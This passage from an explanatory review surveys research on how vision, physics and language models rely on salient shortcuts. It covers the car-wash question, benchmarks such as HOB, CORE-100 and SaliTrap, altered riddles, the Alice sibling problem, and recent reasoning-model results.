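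A gap in the training speeds had a similar effect. When the training videos contained only very slow and very fast balls, the model made medium-speed balls slow down or speed up towards one of those extremes. With a narrower gap, it predicted most of the missing speeds correctly. In collisions, errors were small when the pair of starting speeds lay inside the convex hull of the training pairs and large when it lay outside. Hull membership is more informative here than it was for photographs, because only two numbers vary and the training data surround the gap.

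More varied training data greatly improved the models' handling of new combinations. Kang and colleagues built scenes from four of eight kinds of object, which gives 70 possible combinations, and asked people to judge whether the generated videos looked physically plausible. When the training set covered 6 combinations, 67% of the videos of unseen combinations looked implausible, compared with 10% when it covered 60. The larger set also had ten times as many videos, but the error rate on familiar combinations hardly changed, from 3% to 2%, which suggests that variety mattered more than volume. A smaller model trained on all 60 combinations still had a 24% error rate on new ones.

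### Accurate orbits without the law of gravitation

A model can also predict a whole sequence accurately without learning the rule that generated it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions.

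They then tested the transformer's inductive bias by training it further on small new tasks. The answers depended only on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine future motion in Newtonian mechanics. If the transformer had organised its predictions around these quantities, it would have given similar answers for similar states. Instead, it often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for different ones.

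In a more direct test, the team trained the transformer to predict gravitational force, then used a program to search for a formula that matched the predictions. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. When the team gave the true masses and positions to a comparison model, the same search recovered the correct law.

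The comparison is somewhat uneven because a light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, although the force on it does depend on that mass. The positions therefore give the transformer little information about mass, which is one of the quantities in the law. But that would not explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance.

The team found a clue to what such models learn instead by training some on Othello, a board game in which players place discs on a grid. The team first trained them to predict moves, then to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often had errors but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true ones. The models had kept the distinctions between boards that they needed to predict the next move and lost others.

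In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure with orbits to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions, which was to divide each coordinate into 7,000 bins and give each bin its own symbol. The symbols for neighbouring positions were therefore initially no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training, the network's internal representations of the symbols formed only a rough map of space. A network with such a map cannot calculate distances precisely, and the law of gravitation depends on distance.

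Liu and colleagues instead gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the training inputs, which kept small errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. They then measured how accurately a linear readout of the network's internal activity could recover the force on the planet and the geometry of its ellipse, which Kepler had used to describe orbits before Newton explained them. A score of 1 means perfect recovery.

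| Past positions available | Score for force | Score for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network given only two past positions cannot fit a whole ellipse, but it can work out the next position from the planet's current motion and the force on it. A network given 100 can fit the curve and continue it. Being able to read a quantity out of a network linearly does not prove that the network uses it, and the simulations involved a single planet around a fixed sun. Still, changing only the length of the input changed what the network represented. The networks given more past positions also made more accurate forecasts, so choosing between them by prediction error would favor the one that fits ellipses.

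## Language models and the unstated condition

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. The question includes the distance but leaves this condition unstated. Because distance decides most choices between walking and driving, a model that relies on it here is using a shortcut.

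### The test of 53 models

Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to 53 models, which had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. When Wunderlich asked each model once, 11 chose "drive". Only five did so every time when asked ten times:

| Correct answers out of ten | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |

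The five were Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three Google models: Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements, gave the same two options to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive", a lower score than seven of the models got.

Some correct answers came with reasons that had nothing to do with the car. Perplexity's Sonar first answered "drive", with the explanation that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In all ten later runs the explanation was the same, but the answer was "walk".

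IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think it* reports that some commenters blamed the question for giving too little information. The car might already be at the car wash, for example. People also tend to assume that a sincere question has no obvious answer, so they may look for a reading in which walking makes sense. The 28.5% of people who chose "walk" give this objection some support, but they were choosing between two buttons with nothing at stake and may not have thought about it.

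However, ambiguity can't explain most of the models' errors. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was at home and the car was parked in the driveway. The model then recommended driving in only 6 of 20 trials, up from none without this information. In Wunderlich's test, too, models mostly cited the short distance and the fuel saved, not a car that was already there.

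Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, said the models that fail are typically small or have extended reasoning switched off. Wunderlich's results fit this only partly. The reasoning version of Grok-4-1 was right eight times out of ten and the non-reasoning version was never right, but Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice.

Hay's colleague Marina Danilevsky added that the question no longer works because models have since learned it from the internet. But when Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car. The Car Wash Is 50 Meters* later polled 35 models, 22 chose walking and 12 chose driving, so not every model had learned it. Still, a famous question is a poor test once its answer may be in the training data, and even a new question can't show why a model answered correctly.

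### Shifting a decision and gating it

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how the distance and the unstated condition combine. A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability. The team used seven models with publicly available weights, which let them read these probabilities directly. They prompted each model for a final answer straight away and calculated

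s = ln P(walk) − ln P(drive).

A positive score favours walking. A score of 2.2, for instance, means that "walk" is about nine times as probable as "drive".

The team calculated this score at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for two errands. One was washing a car, which always requires driving. The other was buying coffee, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far.

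If the condition gates the decision, it settles the answer whatever the distance. The car-wash score is then negative everywhere, and its curve is flat. If the condition only shifts the decision, distance matters as much as it does for coffee, and the condition adds a roughly constant push towards driving:

car-wash score at distance d ≈ coffee score at distance d + δ,

where δ is a negative number.

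In all seven models, the condition shifted the decision without gating it. The car-wash curve fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee curve, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. The average shift ranged from −2.0 to −10.1. Four of the models show how the two parts add up:

| Model | Coffee score at 10 m | Car-wash score at 10 m | Drives for coffee from | Drives to car wash from | Average shift |
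|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km | −10.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km | −2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km | −2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m | −2.5 |

Six of the seven models favoured walking to a car wash 100 metres away, no matter how the team phrased the question. They switched to driving only when the distance reached some point between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

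GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to the car wash at every distance, but its score fell as the distance grew. It was right because it had only a weak preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a modest shift towards driving was enough to change its answer. When the errand was replacing a flat tyre at a tyre shop, the average shift was only −0.5, and the model favoured walking at 10 metres. In Wunderlich's test, where models also had to give a reason, the same model chose "drive" in only one run out of ten.

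This resembles the kernel that learned 0.8s + 0.2c. The models use the condition, but the distance can outweigh it. When Li and colleagues removed or changed the stated distance, every model moved towards driving. Changing the stated purpose of the trip had smaller and less consistent effects, although the size of the difference depended heavily on the replacement wording.

A large enough shift in a model's scores can produce the right answer every time. In a similar test, the team varied the price at a cheaper shop that did not offer the service the user needed. Five of six models rejected that shop at every price, even though their scores still changed with the price. Such a model could pass a test without treating the condition as decisive, then fail when a cue is stronger.

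The sweep covers only three errands in which the car must be present, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B even favoured walking to a coffee shop 100 kilometres away. These scores may therefore be a poor guide to what the models recommend when they can reason first.

### Which conditions models miss

To see how widespread the problem is, Li and colleagues built the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts, and gave each prompt to 14 models ten times. In 142 of the prompts, an unstated condition overrules a salient cue, such as a short distance or a low price. The conditions are of five types:

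| What the condition concerns | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of an object at the destination | the car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedure or timing | the shop is closed | 81.7% |
| Scope of a service | a petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability of the means | a person can't carry a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity of a precondition | a car can't be driven on a flat tyre | 93.3% |

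Average accuracy across all 142 prompts was 84.2%, so the car-wash question is harder for models than most questions of its kind. Presence prompts were the hardest type for 12 of the 14 models. On these, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 91.1% of the time, GPT-5.4 60.6%, and Llama 4 Scout 29.4%.

Accuracy also depended on the strength of the cue. For 19 scenarios, the team wrote versions with a strong, a medium and a weak cue, such as a car wash 50 metres, a ten-minute walk or 2 miles away. The models could write full answers in this test, and their average accuracy was 70.0% with the strong cue, 76.1% with the medium one and 84.3% with the weak one. This is the pattern one would expect if the cue and the condition favour opposite answers.

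HOB also includes 141 prompts with the condition removed, such as walking to the car wash to buy a gift card. Eleven of the 14 models were less accurate on these than on the prompts where the condition applied, which suggests that some of their correct answers came from a general preference for the cautious option. But the two versions differed in length by about ten words on average, so other changes in wording might explain the drop. A second language model graded the answers, and human annotators agreed with its grades 89.7% of the time overall, but less often when the condition was absent.

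### Scoring both versions of a question

Li and colleagues therefore built a second benchmark, CORE-100, from 100 minimal pairs. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" changes which choice is better, because a couch is too heavy to carry on foot and a lamp is not. The two versions of each scenario differ in length by at most two words.

The team made the pairs in four steps:

1. Draft 141 candidate scenarios with the help of a language model.
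2. Ask five people to choose the better action in each version, with nobody seeing two versions of the same scenario.
3. Ask two other people to check that only the intended fact differs.
4. Keep a pair only if at least four of the five raters agree on each version and the preferred action reverses.

These checks also exclude scenarios whose best action people dispute, which resolves much of the complaint about ambiguity. In July 2026, the team gave the finished pairs to ten models as a choice between two options and sampled each answer seven times.

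The cautious answer is the one that the condition would require, such as driving to the car wash. Selectivity measures how much more often a model gives that answer when the condition holds:

selectivity = P(cautious answer, condition holds) − P(cautious answer, condition removed).

A model that is always right scores 1, and one that ignores the condition scores 0, even if it always gives the cautious answer. The second model would have perfect accuracy on a test that includes only questions where the condition holds.

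GPT-5.4 gave the cautious answer 91.6% of the time when the condition held and 30.6% of the time when it did not, so its selectivity is 0.916 − 0.306 = 0.610. Its accuracy would be 91.6% on a one-sided test, which includes only the versions where the condition holds. It was right 69.4% of the time on the versions where the condition did not hold, so its accuracy over both is (91.6 + 69.4)/2 = 80.5%.

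The one-sided figure overstates accuracy by 11.1 percentage points. In general, the overstatement is

½ × (rate of applying an absent condition − rate of missing a real one).

For GPT-5.4 that is ½ × (30.6 − 8.4) = 11.1 points. One-sided accuracy flatters any model that errs more often by applying a condition that is absent than by missing one that is present. All ten models did:

| Model | Cautious answer, condition holds | Cautious answer, condition removed | Selectivity |
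|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 19% | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 25% | 0.653 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.410 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition, but ranked fourth because it often applied conditions that were absent. The human raters had a selectivity of 0.867, higher than all the models except DeepSeek V4 Pro. That comparison favours the humans somewhat, because their agreement determined which scenarios the team kept.

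### Applying a condition that is absent

Whether a model misses a condition or applies an absent one, its answer stays the same when the edited word should change it. Taking each model's most frequent answer to each version gives 1,000 pairs of answers across the ten models. Both answers were correct in 720 pairs. In 216, the model gave the cautious answer to both versions, and in 62 it followed the cue in both. In one pair the two answers were swapped, and one had no most frequent answer. In almost every failure, then, the model did not respond to the edit, which resembles the overinvariance of image classifiers.

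The models applied absent conditions at similar rates for all five types, from 19% to 28% of the time. Missed conditions were concentrated in the presence type, where the models gave the cautious answer 73% of the time on average, compared with 92% or more for every other type. GPT-5.4 gave it 47% of the time for presence and 100% of the time for the other types. In one scenario, the user is going to a shop across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, and the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

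CORE-100 has only 16 presence scenarios, so these figures are less precise than the overall ones. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 16 right, so not every model has this weakness. The results describe models as of July 2026, and later ones may behave differently.

Stating the condition improves a model's accuracy. Li and colleagues added a clause stating, for example, that the couch is far too heavy to carry, and compared it with an irrelevant clause of similar length about the couch's fabric. The relevant clause raised accuracy by 16 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 points for GPT-OSS-120B and 7 points for GPT-5.4. The irrelevant clause had almost no effect, so the gains came from the content of the relevant clause.

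A model that grades answers can also apply a condition that is absent from the scenario. The team had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers to CORE-100 prompts whose correct choices they already knew. When the grading instructions mentioned the condition that the scenario was designed to test, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in versions without that condition. When the instructions contained only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no errors.

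### Impossible tasks with many numbers

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, studied tasks that cannot work at all. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 items of four types:

| Why the task can't work | Example | Items |
|---|---|---|
| A tool lacks a necessary property | carrying sand in an open funnel | 195 |
| The surroundings stop a tool from working | using a compass in a strong magnetic field | 164 |
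| Time or biology rules it out | studying now to raise a past exam score | 301 |
| A rule rules it out | paying a supermarket with arcade tokens | 485 |

Each item adds details to the problem that suggest a calculation, including six numbers on average. The funnel item, for instance, includes the weight of sand, the maximum load, the walking speed and the price of each trip, and the task is to find the number of trips and the total cost. A correct response points out that the sand would run out of the funnel and includes no calculation.

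Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, did best of the 12 models, with 54.8% of its responses correct. GPT-5.5, from the same month, reached 45.5%. Eight models were below 30%, and MiniMax-M2.7 came last with 8.8%. All 12 failed on the same 207 items.

Wu and colleagues rewrote prompts when a model spotted the problem too easily and kept the ones that caused failures, so these rates don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. The four models they used to screen the prompts, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the 12 they tested.

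SaliTrap also contains no matching tasks that are possible, so a model that objected to every request would score 100%. Its results differ sharply from those of CORE-100. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity on CORE-100 but scored 14.4% on SaliTrap, while GPT-5.4 ranked ninth of ten on CORE-100 and scored 41.2% on SaliTrap. One likely reason is that CORE-100 offers the right action as one of two options, whereas SaliTrap requires the model to turn down the user's request.

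Items with more numbers had lower success rates in all four categories. They also drew more responses that started with a calculation and mentioned the problem only later. This fits the idea that salient details compete with the unstated condition. But the comparison is between different items, and those with more numbers may have been harder in other ways.

Many incorrect responses mentioned the problem. GLM-5.1 declined the task in 27.1% of its responses, but in 44.0% it raised the problem early and continued anyway. Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked only about the underlying fact, without the task. The models then answered correctly in 90.1% to 96.5% of cases. When the team kept the task but added a hint that it might be impossible, the rate ranged from 60.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 98.8% for GLM-5.1.

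The team concludes that the task framing suppresses knowledge the models have. The conclusion is sound for these cases but unsurprising, because the original responses had already mentioned the problem. The team did not run this test on responses that never mentioned it, which made up 28.6% to 60.0% of all responses, depending on the model.

### Whether better prompts fix the problem

Wu and colleagues report large gains from a short instruction to check, before answering, whether the tools and conditions make the task possible. Across all 1,145 items, the instruction raised GLM-5.1's success rate from 25.9% to 57.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. Two other instructions helped less, including one that required the model to state first whether the task was feasible.

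Jo found an even larger effect on the car-wash question, with the distance set at 100 metres. Without special instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended driving in 20 trials, and telling it that it was an expert adviser made no difference. When Jo added the STAR method, a technique for answering interview questions that asks for the situation, task, action and result in that order, the model recommended driving in 17 of 20 trials. Adding details about the user and the car raised this to 19, and further background on the situation raised it to all 20.

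Jo attributes the gain to the "task" step. In all 17 successful trials, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash or otherwise made the car the main subject. In the three failures, it described the task in terms of the person. Writing down the goal puts the unstated condition into the text the model uses to produce its answer.

The effect depended on the rest of the prompt. In a second study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), the same short prompt produced the right answer in all 100 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Jo did not test this newer model without the STAR method, so it might have succeeded anyway. When the method was part of an interview-coaching product's prompt of more than 60 lines, the success rate fell to 0% with one user profile and 30% with another. The longer prompt also told the model to lead with specifics. In a separate trial,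 the model first recommended walking, then worked through the four steps and concluded that the car had to be driven there.

Li and colleagues tested three similar instructions on both versions of the CORE-100 scenarios. The table shows the change in selectivity:

| Model | Think step by step | List necessary conditions | Break down the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 |
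| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 |

Only DeepSeek R1's gain of 0.041 was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Listing the necessary conditions hardly changed how often GPT-5.4 met a real condition, but made it apply absent conditions 4.9 percentage points more often. A fourth instruction was to imagine that the most salient resource or place was unavailable. It made DeepSeek R1 apply absent conditions 31 percentage points more often and cut its selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53. A test that included only real conditions would have shown almost no change.

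The gains in SaliTrap could partly come from the same side effect. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Jo tested their prompts on matching tasks without the condition, so a prompt that merely made models more cautious would also have raised the scores. Jo's evidence is stronger on this point, because the successful responses named the car as the thing that had to move.

Extra caution does not explain every gain, though. On HOB, an instruction to list the necessary conditions raised the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 answered correctly all ten times from 71.8% to 82.4% when the condition held, and from 58.9% to 70.9% when it was absent. Li and colleagues can't say why the same instruction failed on CORE-100, since the two benchmarks differ in wording, format and grading.

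The format may be part of the reason. CORE-100 asks for the choice on the first line of the response, so a model that does no hidden reasoning has to choose before it writes out any conditions or steps. Jo's second study suggests that answering first can cancel the benefit of such instructions. The format can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek R1 reasons before it answers and still gained little. Running the same prompts on both versions of each scenario, with the answer at the end, would help separate the effect of the format from that of the instructions.

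## Language models on altered versions of familiar problems

The car-wash question resembles many everyday choices between walking and driving. Other questions resemble one famous problem whose answer appears widely online. If someone changes the detail that determines the answer, a model may still give the original answer.

### Why a familiar form is salient

Language models first learn to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. When a passage in that text looks like a well-known puzzle, the known answer nearly always follows, so the puzzle's form is highly predictive. The form is also highly available, because most of the words in an altered version still match it, while the altered detail may be a single clause.

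In a classic riddle, a boy and his father are in a car crash and the father dies. At the hospital, the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The solution is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. An altered version leaves out the father's death and describes the surgeon as "the boy's father". Although the answer is now in the question, users reported in 2024 that GPT-4o and other chatbots still answered "mother".

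Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that 999 in 1,000 training texts with this form continue with "mother" and one continues with "father". From the form alone, the model's log-odds in favour of "mother" are ln 999, or about 6.9. Suppose also that the clause about the father subtracts 4 from the log-odds. In a question with nothing else to favour either answer, the clause would make "father" 98% likely. In the riddle, the log-odds still favour "mother" by 2.9, a probability of 95%. The model uses the clause but gives it too little weight, and because altered riddles are so rare, correcting the error would hardly reduce the training loss.

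People post altered riddles online, so some of these inputs are in-distribution. But researchers write most of the test versions themselves, and failure rates on those are weak evidence of how often models make such errors in ordinary use.

### Ciphers and school arithmetic

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argued that the training objective makes such errors predictable. One of their tests used a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but 13% when it was improbable. The team later tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. It was much more accurate than earlier models, but still did better when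 the answer was probable.

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned questions from GSM8K, a standard set of primary-school word problems, into templates with interchangeable names and numbers. Many models scored lower on the new versions. Adding one irrelevant clause lowered performance more, by up to 65%. In one example, a question about how many kiwis someone has mentions that five of them are smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five.

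Changing the numbers in familiar problems gave weaker evidence of a deficit in better models. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, point out that GPT-4o, and even the small Llama 3 8B, handled the altered problems well. They looked for a simpler question that would still expose a weakness.

### Alice's brothers and sisters

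In one problem template, a girl called Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must answer "How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also her brother's sister. The tempting wrong answer is M, the number paired with the word "sisters" in the problem.

The team wrote four versions with different small numbers and gave each one to each model at least 30 times per prompt style. GPT-4 was right almost every time when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but almost never when she had four sisters and one brother. Across all four versions, GPT-4o was right 59% of the time on average, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models were below 40%, and several never gave a correct answer.

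Three control questions kept the family and changed only what the model had to find:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | N |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | N + M |
| How many girls are there in total? | M + 1 |

Models did well on all of these controls, including some models that had failed the original problem completely. The last control is the most informative because it has the same answer as the original and requires counting Alice as a girl. The models could identify Alice as a girl and do the sum, so their errors on the original came from failing to use that fact or giving it too little weight.

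Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that models fail to recognise the common structure of the four versions. This explains why accuracy varies, but not why particular numbers raise or lower it. The versions also differ in whether the brothers or the sisters are mentioned first, so the numbers may not be the only cause of the variation. The team names the small variety of problems as a key limitation.

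### Sentence patterns tied to subject areas

A model can also associate a grammatical pattern with a topic. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and another verb. If training sentences with this pattern are usually about geography, the pattern alone helps predict that the answer is a country. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with the same pattern.

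To test the effect under controlled conditions, they further trained three sizes of OLMo-2, an openly available language model, on 21,606 examples stating facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or an author's book, had its own grammatical pattern. They worded the sentences to state only that two things were associated, so that the wording would not reveal the topic.

The team then asked the models to complete the facts, using either the pattern from training or one that belonged to another subject. The results for the largest model, with 13 billion weights, were:

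| Wording | Pattern for this subject | Pattern for another subject |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

The model's ability to complete a fact depended heavily on a pattern unrelated to whether the fact was true. Replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference if the pattern stayed the same. The smallest model, with 1 billion weights, showed a similar drop with the training wording, from 93% to 42%, so greater size did not solve the problem.

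Random words usually stopped the model from giving the answer, so the "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" example is an extreme case. The right-hand column also measures performance under distribution shift, because the further training always paired each kind of fact with its own pattern.

The evidence for models already in use is less convincing. For each item, Shaib and colleagues classed a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with it and unfamiliar if the model answered incorrectly. They then replaced words in the templates with synonyms. On a task that sorts tweets by sentiment, GPT-4o scored 69% with the familiar templates and 36% with the unfamiliar ones. But this method would produce a gap even if familiarity had no effect, because a prompt that a model gets wrong is likely to remain difficult after a slight rewording. The team also could not confirm that GPT-4o had trained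 on these templates, and did not test any reasoning models.

### Medical questions without the usual answer

Medical exam questions also have a familiar form, in which a list of symptoms leads to a standard diagnosis or treatment. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took questions from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". They kept 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice.

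All six models became less accurate. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost 8.8 and 16.2 percentage points. GPT-4o lost 36.8 points and Llama 3.3-70B lost 38.2. Out of 68 questions, DeepSeek-R1 answered six fewer correctly and Llama answered 26 fewer.

A model that matches symptoms to a familiar answer would fail in this way, because the best remaining match is now wrong. But the change also makes the questions harder for anyone, because the solver has to rule out every other option instead of recognising a good one, and exam writers seldom make "none" the correct answer. Testing doctors on both versions would show how much of the drop comes from the new format.

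### Easy questions in late 2026

The best models have improved quickly on trick questions in text. SimpleBench contains such questions, along with others about space, time and social situations. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, it has 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each, and a model's score is its average over five runs. The human baseline is 83.7%.

| Model | Score | Date |
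|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 41.7% | 2024 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | November 2025 |
| Claude Fable | 81.9% | June 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% | September 2026 |

The score for Gemini 3 Pro comes from SimpleBench's own leaderboard, and Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on benchmarks, reported Claude Fable's lead in June. By November 2026, the SimpleBench team had struck out its statement that people outperform every tested model. The 86.6% figure comes from Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), which also describes the human test. Nine people answered 25 questions each, and with only 225 answers, the baseline has a margin of error of about five points even before allowing for differences between people. The best models therefore score about the same as this group, but there is too little data to show that they have overtaken it.

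An average score can hide unreliable answers to particular questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, measures reliability directly with 544 elementary prompts in families of four closely related versions. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

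The team tested 18 models. The top five were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but averaged only 85.8% on a stricter measure, which counts a family of versions as solved only if the model gets every version right on every attempt. The best score on this measure was 92.4%, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

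These failures came from about 14% of families, and even there the models were right on roughly four attempts in five. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get all four versions right on four attempts each only 0.97¹⁶ = 61% of the time. The actual average was 85.8%, so some questions are much harder for a model than others.

Kelly and colleagues built each family in the benchmark around a prompt that at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had answered wrongly at least once in four attempts. They also chose prompts on which a failure would look absurd. The benchmark therefore does not estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception.

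### What longer reasoning fixes

Asking an ordinary model to think carefully did not stop its accuracy from varying between versions of the Alice question. Training a model to reason at length helped more, though unevenly. To reduce the chance that reasoning models had already been trained on the question, Nezhurina and colleagues used less familiar variants. In one, Alice has N male and M female friends, everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else, and nobody has other friends. The question is how many female friends one of Alice's male friends has, and the answer is again M + 1.

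| Model | MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems | Friends question |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled into Llama 70B | 94.5% | 53.7% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled into Llama 8B | 89.1% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled into Qwen 32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

A distilled model is trained on another model's outputs, in this case its written reasoning. Most of the larger reasoning models averaged between 30% and 60% across the friends question and two harder ones, while the largest ordinary models averaged well below 20%. But the reasoning models' accuracy varied strongly with the numbers in the questions. Two closed models, o1-preview and o3-mini, averaged above 70% and varied much less. These models all date from 2024 and early 2025, and the later rise in SimpleBench scores suggests that current models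 would do better.

The medical results fit the same pattern, since the two reasoning models lost the least accuracy. Writing out the steps gives a model more chances to use a detail it would otherwise discount. But it can also lead the model to repeat the familiar solution, and the extra text then reinforces the error.

On Humanity's First Exam, longer reasoning produced far smaller gains on visual tasks than on text and symbols, probably because reasoning works with what the model has already extracted from the image. If the model has not registered the colour of a letter, for example, longer reasoning doesn't supply it.

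The way developers train reasoning models may preserve some shortcuts. Many of these models learn by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for correct final answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, argue that such rewards favour a shortcut when it is easier to learn than the reasoning and predicts the training reward just as well. They derive a lower limit on a model's average loss on new kinds of problem,

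loss ≥ (1 − η) × δ,

where η is the share of kinds of problem on which the shortcut works and δ is the least loss it causes on the others. The number of training examples does not appear, so more data of the same kind would not help. Data that covers more kinds of problem would, and so might rewards for correct intermediate steps.

The conclusion depends on strong assumptions. In the theory, reasoning adds nothing to the training reward once the model has the shortcut, and the model then relies on the shortcut alone. In practice, the shortcut often fails on real training problems, which may be why reasoning models improved as much as they did.

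### Telling the explanations apart

Several explanations can account for a wrong answer to an altered problem, and each suggests a different test:

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Random inconsistency | Ask the same question many times | Errors vary, and the most common answer is right |
| Weak perception | Replace the picture with an accurate description | The errors disappear |
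| Test leakage | Write a new problem with the same structure | A high score on the old problem does not carry over |
| Reasonable reading of an odd question | Rule out the other reading, or ask people | The errors disappear, or people give the same answer |
| Discounted feature | Make the decisive fact more prominent without adding information | Accuracy rises |

An earlier version of *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) counted the answers that models gave over 60 attempts at the Alice question with four sisters and one brother. The most common answer was 4, the number of sisters in the question, instead of 5. Random inconsistency therefore does not explain these errors, and taking a majority vote over many attempts would make the wrong answer more likely. On Humanity's First Exam, by contrast, the top models were usually right even in the question families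 where they sometimes failed, so voting should remove some of those errors.

Weak perception can't explain errors on questions that contain only text. It is the most plausible explanation for many of the visual errors, but a model could also detect a detail and discount it. Giving the model the same scene in words would distinguish these two cases.

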